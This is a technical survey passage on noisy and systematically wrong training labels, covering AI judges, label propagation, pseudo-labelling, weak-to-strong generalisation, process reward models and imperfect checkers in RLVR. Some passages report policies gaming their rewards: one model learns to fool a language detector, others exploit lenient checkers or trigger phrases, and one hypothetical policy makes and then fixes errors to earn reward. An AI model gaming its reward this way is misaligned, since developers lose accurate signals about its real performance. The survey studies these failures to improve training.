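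Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new labels. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. On MT-Bench, also judged by a language model, Notus scored 7.30 out of 10 and Zephyr scored 7.34. The new labels made almost no measurable difference. In many of the pairs whose winner changed, the two answers may have been about equally good, or these benchmarks may be too insensitive to detect a benefit. Because Argilla removed the fault and changed the scoring rule together, the comparison cannot show how much harm the fault alone did.

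### Value choices hidden in the labels

Reducing several ratings to one winner involves a choice of values, even without a fault. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the dataset's chosen answer on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to measure safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below the 50% expected by chance.

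The result shows that UltraFeedback's labels offer almost no guidance about safety, at least as this scorer measures it. It doesn't show that the "chosen" answers are usually the unsafe ones, because in many random pairs neither answer raises a safety issue, and the scorer's choice between them may mean little. A developer who treats "chosen" as "better in every respect" will train a model on a trade-off that nobody stated. Keeping the separate ratings beside the final label lets later users see the trade-off and change it.

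### Judging difficult material

Developers most want to use AI judges where human experts are scarce, which is also where the judges are hardest to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

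Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only these preferences, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

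The best judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none of their scores clearly differed from chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Errors in the human labels explain only part of the gap. If every pair has a right answer and errors are independent, the earlier formula for agreement between annotators implies that researchers who agree 77% of the time are each wrong about 13% of the time. The best judge, which matches their labels 60% of the time, would then be wrong about 36% of the time.

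Some of Fable 5's errors were systematic. It matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched them on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, where guessing would have matched about nine. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, and in most preference datasets a close answer to the prompt is desirable. Still, the judges did not follow the instruction, so giving a judge a written principle does not guarantee that it will apply it.

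In one case, more reasoning helped the judge, raising Fable 5's score from 48% with little to 60% with the most. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the benchmark may understate what both could do.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better judge, so developers have to compare each new judge with experts on the material it will label.

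## Spreading labels from labelled to unlabelled examples

Experts can label only a small share of difficult material, so a developer may have a few hundred expert labels and many thousands of unlabelled examples. Semi-supervised learning uses both, either by passing labels between similar examples or by training on pseudo-labels.

### Label propagation on a similarity graph

Zhu and Ghahramani introduced label propagation in 2002. It links similar examples and lets labels travel along the links. Zhu (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*, sets the strength of a link from the distance d between two examples:

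w = e^(−d²/α²)

The developer chooses α. A link to an example at distance α is about 20 times as strong as a link to one at distance 2α, so an example's inferred label depends mostly on its nearest neighbours.

For a yes-or-no label, each labelled example has a value of 1 or 0. The procedure then repeats two steps until the values stop changing:

1. Replace every example's value with the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by link strength.
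2. Reset the labelled examples to the labels that people gave them.

The final values do not depend on the starting values of the unlabelled examples, as long as each of these connects to a labelled one, directly or through others. They can also be calculated in one go:

f_U = (I − P_UU)⁻¹ P_UL Y_L

Y_L contains the human labels, and f_U contains the values of the unlabelled examples. P_UL contains the relative strengths of the links from unlabelled examples to labelled ones, and P_UU contains those of the links between unlabelled examples. At this fixed point, every unlabelled example's value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values. The developer usually turns values above 0.5 into the label 1. Researchers still build on this averaging rule. For instance, *DynLP* (2026) uses it to update the labels as batches of data change.

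Suppose five examples form a line, and people have labelled only the two at the ends. The first should be 1 and the last should be 0.

| Situation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| First label wrongly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First label wrongly 0, third labelled 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both labels right, first link a tenth as strong | 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |

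One wrong label changes all three unlabelled values to exactly 0, which looks more certain than 0.25 or 0.5.

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, interpret an unlabelled example's value as the chance that a walk from it ends at a label of 1. The walk follows links at random, favouring strong ones, until it meets a labelled example. If one label is wrong, an unlabelled example's value is therefore off by the chance that a walk from it ends at that label. For the three unlabelled examples in the line, these chances are 75%, 50% and 25%.

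More labelled neighbours reduce the damage because they stop walks that would otherwise reach the wrong label. In the table's third row, the label on the third example keeps the mistake from affecting the fourth at all. An example with equal links to ten labelled neighbours changes by 0.1 if one of their labels is wrong. If the link to the mislabelled neighbour is nine times as strong as each of the others, the change is 0.5. A weak link reduces the influence of right and wrong labels equally, as the last row shows.

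Every walk ends at a labelled example, so the labels' influences on any one example add up to 1. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the average label therefore has as much influence as if it alone decided 100 examples. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, they have 5% of the total influence on average. The errors cluster, as they do in LiRE's ranked lists, and a mislabelled example in a region with no other labels determines the labels inferred for the whole region.

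### When neighbours can overrule a label

Resetting the human labels after each round assumes that they are all correct. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, instead let each example mix its neighbours' values with its own original label:

F ← λSF + (1 − λ)Y

The fixed point is F = (1 − λ)(I − λS)⁻¹Y, where S contains the scaled link strengths, Y contains the original labels, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A labelled example can now end up with a different label from the one a person gave it.

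If ten labelled examples have equal links between every pair and one is mislabelled, spreading from the other nine corrects the wrong label when λ is above about 0.53. Zhou and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments, which would correct this mistake but also overwrite a correct label on an example that really does differ from its neighbours. No value of λ would correct the line of five after the first label went wrong, because no label of 1 remains.

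*Optimizing Diffusion Rate and Label Reliability in a Graph-Based Semi-supervised Classifier* (2022) points out that each entry of (I − λS)⁻¹ measures how much label information one example receives from another. An auditor can use this matrix to find the human labels with the widest influence and check those first.

According to *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020), when a very small share of examples is labelled, the original method gives nearly every unlabelled example the same value, with sharp spikes at the labelled ones. A cut-off of 0.5 may then put almost everything in one class. Zhu and colleagues correct such imbalances by adjusting the values to match the expected proportions of the two classes. But if the developer estimates those proportions from ten labels, one wrong label shifts the estimate by ten percentage points, which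 affects decisions about every unlabelled example.

The links between examples can also be wrong. Zhu linked newsgroup posts that shared many words. Most of one post's nearest neighbours came from the same discussion, but the fifth-nearest had a different subject line and contained the same author's signature. If labels spread along such links, a judgment about one post's content can spread to another because the same person signed both. With preference labels, a developer must also decide what makes two pairs of answers similar, and a measure that mostly reflects length or format will spread errors between pairs that are alike in length or format.

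### Pseudo-labels and the confident mistake

Pseudo-labelling spreads labels without a graph. A developer trains a model on the human labels, adds only its most confident predictions to the training set, then retrains the model and repeats the process. Zhu warned in 2005 that a mistake can reinforce itself in this way.

This confidence filter keeps only pairs with wide score gaps, so it removes most wrong labels on pairs with similar scores, much as pairing the top and bottom of a ranking does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 80% confidence requires a gap of 1.4 points and 99% requires 4.6. But a reward model that greatly overrates long answers will score a long, poor answer far above a short, good one, and the filter will keep that wrong label.

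Suppose a reward model labels 1,000 pairs. It gets 180 close calls wrong, and in another 90 pairs it prefers a long, poor answer. The filter might then have this effect:

| | All pairs | Confident pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 730 | 450 |
| Wrong labels on close calls | 180 | 9 |
| Wrong labels favouring a long, poor answer | 90 | 80 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 27% | 17% |
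| Share that wrongly favour length | 9% | 15% |

The filter lowers the overall error rate but raises the share of labels that teach the wrong lesson about length.

How easily human labels can correct such a mistake depends partly on the confidence threshold. In Bradley–Terry training, a label's effect on the score gap is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the opposite outcome. If the model is 99% sure of a wrong preference, a pseudo-label repeating it has a weight of 0.01 and a human label contradicting it has a weight of 0.99, so it would take 99 pseudo-labels to balance one human label. At 80% confidence, it would take only four.

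### Pseudo-labels in reward learning

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this approach in reward learning. It built on an existing method, PEBBLE, and trained simulated robots from comparisons of short recordings. The reward model also labelled pairs that nobody had compared, and these labels were kept only if the model's confidence was above 99%, or 99.9% on three of the tasks. Before this filtering, each training batch had four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

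In a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 answers to match a policy trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. In a walking task, SURF improved on PEBBLE most with only 50 or 100 answers. Thresholds between 97% and 99.9% gave similar results in the walking task, but 95% gave worse results. Park and colleagues suggest that a task with only two possible labels may need a stricter threshold than the 95% typical of earlier work on images.

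SURF also infers labels by cropping. If a person preferred one recording to another, it applies the same preference to shortened versions of the two. This also improved results, but it could produce a wrong label if the crop removed the moment that decided the choice, such as a fall.

In these experiments, a program supplied the initial labels using the true reward, so they were all correct. The results show that pseudo-labels can extend a small set of correct labels, but not how an annotator's mistakes would spread.

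In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models with a threshold of 80%. They took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench after training on the visible labels alone ("before") and after three rounds of pseudo-labelling ("after").

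| Model | Labels used | Before | After | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | One sixteenth | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B | One quarter | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |

Llama3-8B thus gained 88% of the improvement that the hidden labels would have given it, and Gemma-2B gained 76%. He and colleagues note that using every pseudo-label leaves the model performing as before.

A third model, PairRM, shows how an average can hide a growing error. It was already a reward model, so He and colleagues gave it no further human labels. Its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary Chat category favouring long answers while Chat Hard favours short ones, and to the difficulty of doing well on both with a small model. This fits the pattern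 of a strengthening bias towards length. The larger Llama3-8B improved on Chat Hard, from 40.8% to 59.2%.

However, PairRM's accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, so self-training does not always reinforce a systematic error. He and colleagues think PairRM had originally seen too few safety examples, but that doesn't fully explain the gain, because PairRM itself labelled the added examples. They also warn that errors could spread if the first model is too weak to label accurately, though they expect the threshold to limit this substantially.

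Later variants use different filtering criteria. *LEASE* (2024) requires a pseudo-label to have low uncertainty as well as high confidence. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) applies a threshold to the probabilities from a separate labelling model calibrated on existing labels. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels single answers instead of pairs, marking an answer as a winner if its reward is above a cut-off, and proves that a best cut-off exists under its assumptions. But Bradley–Terry training on answers to the same prompt determines only the differences between their scores, so the scores for one prompt may all be higher than those for another. A shared cut-off could then mark every answer to a hard prompt as a loser.

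### Why a student can be more accurate than its labels

Researchers call the model that supplies the labels the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Students often avoid some of their teacher's mistakes, although a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would copy them all.

Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of answer pairs. If the mistakes are spread evenly across groups of similar pairs, about 80% of the labels in each group are right. A student that learns one rule per group will learn the right one, and its error rate could approach zero. But if the 20% includes every pair in which the worse answer contains a table, all the labels in that group are wrong, and the student learns that tables are good.

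Burns and colleagues made this question prominent in 2023 with experiments on what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on a weaker model's predictions, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

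The usual explanation is that the strong model has already learned much of what the task requires, and the weak labels only indicate which task to do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore stresses checking whether the student can already answer a question correctly before trying to improve the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. This helps if the student is right where it disagrees with the teacher, but if the student is confidently wrong, it can reinforce the error, as pseudo-labelling can.

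*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists other theories, in which the student can represent more than the teacher, is penalised more heavily for complex solutions, or stops training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. Work summarised in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) found that the student's gain correlates with how far it departs from the teacher. Close agreement with the weak labels is therefore not a sign of success, because a student that reproduces every label has not corrected any of the teacher's errors.

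### When wrong labels get corrected

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when a student model corrects its teacher's errors. The wrongly labelled examples must have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student must usually give neighbours the same label. A student that copies a wrong label will then usually mislabel the example's correctly labelled neighbours too, which training discourages.

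The first condition uses a number c and applies to any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that a student could get right. If the set contains a share s of all the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include at least a share c × s of the mislabelled ones. A student that gives all neighbours the same label must then be right on at least that share of the mislabelled examples.

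The test used film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise left the review unlabelled. Two reviews counted as neighbours if one could be a paraphrase of the other. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's representation of each review.

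| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error rate on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error rate on reviews the rule left unlabelled | 16% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. If a student treats all paraphrases alike and is right on 98% of the correctly labelled reviews, these values of c guarantee it corrects at least 83% of the wrong labels on negative reviews, but only 49% on positive ones. The real student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews and made slightly more errors than its teacher on positive ones. Lang and colleagues estimated c with a randomised search that may miss the worst case, so the true values could be lower.

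A student whose only inputs are word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce every label from the rule, and learn nothing about reviews without those words. In general, if the teacher's errors follow a pattern that the student can easily predict, the student can learn the pattern and copy the errors. A judge's preference for long answers is such a pattern, and a more capable student may be better at learning it.

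More recent work tries to keep the useful part of weak supervision and leave out the errors:

- *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with systematic biases. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a training objective designed for noisy labels.
- *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful weak labels for models that check biological reasoning.
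- *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that imitating weaker models directly pulls a strong student down towards their level. It instead takes the difference between two weak models, one better at the task than the other, and applies that difference to the student's own starting model. Errors that the two weak models share should largely cancel.

### Step labels inferred from final answers

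A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its result, so training one requires labels for the steps. In mathematics, developers often know the right final answer but not which steps are sound. They commonly infer the step labels by having a policy continue the solution several times from a given step and comparing the final answers with the known one. The "hard" version of this method labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. The "soft" version uses the share of continuations that reach it as the label.

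This measures whether the policy can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. A wrong step gets a good label if the policy later corrects the error, and a sound step gets a bad label if every continuation from it contains mistakes that lead to a wrong answer.

Under the hard rule, the number of continuations determines which error is more common. The table shows how often a step gets a good label if each continuation succeeds independently with the probability in the first column.

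| Chance that one continuation succeeds | 1 continuation | 8 continuations | 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 99.9% |

These figures are the same for sound and unsound steps. More continuations make a sound step on a hard problem less likely to be mislabelled, but they also give the policy more chances to recover from an unsound one. Using a policy that is better at correcting itself has a similar effect.

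Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven policies with human step labels and found that the inferred labels were right only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Larger policies did not solve the problem. Labels from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters were 63.1% accurate, while those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion were 66.5% accurate.

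Their remedy has two stages. In the first, a judge checks whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This raised label accuracy from 66.5% to 69.3% with the policy and judge that the team used for its training data.

The second stage addresses the remaining errors, especially sound steps with bad labels. The team trained a process reward model on the filtered labels and had it score every step again. Where its score differed from the label by more than 0.3, the score replaced the label. They then retrained the model and repeated the process with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1.

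The resulting models improved considerably on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in mathematical solutions. The F1 score in the table balances performance on solutions with errors against performance on correct ones. The two columns after it are averages across the benchmark's four problem sets.

| Training labels | Average F1 | Accuracy on solutions with errors | Accuracy on correct solutions |
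|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from final answers | 30.4 | 20% | 71% |
| After the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 35% | 72% |
| After repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 47% | 74% |

Nearly all the improvement came from solutions with errors, as one would expect if the original labels had taught the model to accept mistakes that a policy could later fix. In one solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The first model scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it 35.8. In another solution, the score for a correct conversion from base 3 rose from 40.3 to 89.1.

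Xie and colleagues justify the second stage by arguing that few wrong labels remain after the first, so a strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. Their own figures make this doubtful, since about 31% of the filtered labels still disagreed with human ones. The relabelling evidently helped anyway, but it is a form of pseudo-labelling and could entrench any error the model has learned to make confidently.

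The practical benefit was also smaller than one would expect from the F1 scores. Xie and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter policy. The model trained on the original labels chose the right answer 71.5% of the time, which was worse than the 72.7% the policy achieved with a single answer and no reward model. The final model reached 75.9%, but choosing the most common of the eight answers, a rule that can also supply labels during reinforcement learning, reached 75.8%. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the most common answer was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the final model's choice.

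Xie and colleagues did not use their models as rewards in reinforcement learning. In that setting, labelling a mistake as a good step whenever the policy later fixes it could cause a further problem, because a policy rewarded for each good step could earn extra reward by making errors and then correcting them.

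## What training does with wrong labels

Training treats wrong labels the same as right ones, so random errors mainly weaken the signal, while the model can learn systematic errors as if they were correct.

### Random flips weaken a preference

Suppose random errors flip each preference label with probability ε. If the true difference between two answers' scores is Δ, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better answer a chance of σ(Δ) of winning an error-free comparison, where σ is the logistic function. Its chance of winning the recorded label is

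ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

If 20% of the labels are flipped, an answer that people truly prefer 90% of the time is marked as better in only 74% of them. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a score gap of 1.05 points instead of 2.20. The gap is too small but has the right sign, so the policy still moves towards better answers.

| True preference | True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 20% flips | Learned gap, 40% flips |
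|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Large gaps shrink the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, no learned gap can exceed 1.39 points, so strong and overwhelming preferences end up with similar gaps.

A weaker preference also takes more labels to detect. For two answers of similar quality, finding the better one at a flip rate of ε takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips. That is 1.6 times as many at 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

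### Systematic errors can reverse it

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but lets the flip rate ε vary from pair to pair. Wherever ε exceeds 50%, the factor 1 − 2ε is negative and the learned gap has the wrong sign.

Suppose a judge makes mistakes only when the worse answer contains a table and the better one doesn't, and it gets all of these pairs wrong. They make up 5% of the dataset, so its overall error rate is 5%, compared with 20% in the earlier example. But on these pairs, a true preference of 90% becomes 10%, and the gap changes from +2.20 to −2.20. A reward model trained on the labels learns that a table can make up for a worse answer, so the policy adds more tables, and the error then affects far more than 5% of its outputs.

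### Experiments with wrong preference labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how flipped labels affect language models that are small by today's standards. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define which answers were better, corrupted between 5% and 50% of its labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the resulting labels with DPO. They then counted how often the trained policy beat the starting model.

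When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. This fits the formula, because the number of labels needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches 50%. With 45% of labels wrong, the policy still beat the starting model more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues produced the errors in three ways: flipping labels at random, flipping close pairs more often, and adding random noise to each answer's score. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and they concluded that the rate mattered rather than the type. But none of these methods consistently favours answers with a particular property, so the experiment did not test systematic errors.

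The harm from random flips also depends on how easily the model can tell good answers from bad ones. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, represent the examples as two clusters of points, one for each direction of preference. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate on new examples stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

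Here N is the number of labels, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and C is a constant. More labels or tighter clusters bring the tolerable flip rate closer to 50%.

They checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with statements expressing particular attitudes. When the model's internal representations separated the two sides well, accuracy held steady until the flip rate was high, but when the separation was poor, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. A smaller model separated the same statements less well and tolerated fewer flips. The result suggests that flips will do more harm as a policy improves, because its answers become harder to tell apart.

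Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when the flip rate varies between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems right only if the flip rate doesn't depend on an example's content. In the example with tables, the average rate is 5%, but the model still learns the wrong thing.

Xu and colleagues tested flips that did depend on content, flipping pairs according to the answers' lengths, how predictable the text was and how far apart the answers scored. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small model trained with DPO. Accuracy is the share of error-free test pairs that the model ordered correctly. The win rate is how often another language model judged the trained model's answer better than the starting model's.

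| Flipped labels | HH Golden: accuracy | HH Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 87% | 68% | 67% |
| 10% | 94% | 34% | 62% | 60% |
| 20% | 84% | 30% | 59% | 56% |
| 40% | 59% | 27% | 52% | 64% |

On HH Golden, a dialogue dataset, flipping 10% of the labels barely reduced accuracy on test pairs, but the policy wrote worse answers than before training. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell much less and recovered when 40% of the labels were flipped, so the effect depends heavily on the dataset. The experiment had no comparison with purely random flips, so it doesn't show how much of the damage occurred because the flips depended on content.

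*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares random label errors with errors on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain. The experiments used simulated robots and a training method designed to filter out random errors. With 30% of labels wrong, a running robot scored an average of 473 with random errors and 182 with errors on uncertain pairs. A walking robot did better with errors on uncertain pairs, averaging 498 compared with 363 for random errors. Each figure averages only five runs, and the runs varied widely.

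Errors on pairs of similar recordings sometimes did much less harm than random errors. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model got 45.8% of its labels wrong. The policy trained on them scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

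Li and colleagues also tested SURF, the pseudo-labelling method whose original experiments used only correct answers. With imperfect answers, it often did worst of the four methods they compared. They suggest that it amplified the errors by adding labels from its own reward model.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace preference labels with a checker, which gives a reward of 1 to answers it marks as right and 0 to answers it marks as wrong. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker can be a simple program, a set of software tests or an AI judge.

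A checker can accept wrong answers, at a rate ρ⁺, and reject right ones, at a rate ρ⁻. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is the signal that training can use:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

For the rule-based program and the language model whose error rates on maths problems Gupta and Joshi cite from an earlier study, the formula gives these values:

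| Checker | Accepts wrong answers (ρ⁺) | Rejects right answers (ρ⁻) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that weakens a preference.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how J affects training under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method. For each problem, the policy writes several answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

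If p is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- When J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. Errors slow this down but do not change where it ends.
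- When J is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and the policy drifts without improving.
- When J is below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones and eventually take over.

The slowdown grows as the policy improves. The signal J/s from the language model in the table is 51% as strong as a perfect checker's when half of the answers are right, but only 37% as strong when 90% are right. False rejections cause most of this late slowdown, because once nearly every answer is right, most of the zeros are mistakes. In the long run, cutting the policy's errors tenfold takes about three times as many steps with a perfect checker and ten times as many with any false rejections.

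Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the policy trained for only two passes through the data, and real training runs are also finite. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 20.8% with perfect rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

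Gupta and Joshi add that the prediction of equal final accuracy assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty is common, and with it training settles at a point that depends on J, so more steps may not close the accuracy gap. J also doesn't predict every result. They review a study by Lv and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4.

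### When the policy can trigger the error

These calculations assume that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, dropped that assumption. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems, where every answer can be scored exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. With no errors added, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

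Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to fool the language detector and also improved.

Systematically accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the policy learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so learning stalled once those answers all earned the same reward. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing only answers on one side of the right one. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy ended up worse,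 probably because the rewards pushed it to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

In another set of tests, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word or phrase. The outcome depended on how often the policy already used the phrase and whether answers containing it were usually better or worse than average. Common phrases linked to better answers led to a plateau, because the policy could use them and still solve the problem. Common phrases linked to worse answers led to collapse, because the policy also learned the bad habit that came with them. Rare phrases linked to worse answers tended to disappear before they did any harm.

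A made-up example shows why J doesn't predict this. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers use a shortcut that the checker always accepts, although only 5% of those answers are right. Of the remaining answers, 40% are right, and the checker judges them all correctly. Overall, it accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, so J is 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the language model in the table. But the shortcut earns a reward every time, while the other answers earn one only 40% of the time. If the policy switches entirely to the shortcut, its accuracy falls from 36.5% to 5%.

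In this example J can never become negative, because the checker never rejects a right answer. The formula predicts that learning will stall at worst, yet accuracy collapses. The developer could not foresee the collapse from the error rate or J measured before training, because neither shows how the checker's error rate will change during training.

### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much wrong rewards matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to the same problem. With error-free rewards, the average score was 0.890 out of 1. The score stayed within one percentage point of this when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and was two points lower at 30%. It fell substantially at 40% and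 above.

The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say they did not establish a general threshold or test persistent biases.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied wrong answer keys. Earlier work had reported that a model trained on supposedly all-wrong answers improved almost as much as one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check with language models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data.

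Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels left it 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than training it on correct labels. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five published changes to the training method, including one that corrects for a known error rate, did not help.

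Zhu and Kang found similar harm from human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers by arguing that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random flips give J the same value on every problem. A wrong answer key can make J negative on one problem while its average across problems stays high. Suppose the right answer is 15 but the key lists 12, and the policy answers 15 half the time and 12 a tenth of the time. The checker rejects every right answer and accepts a fifth of the wrong ones, so J for this problem is −0.2.

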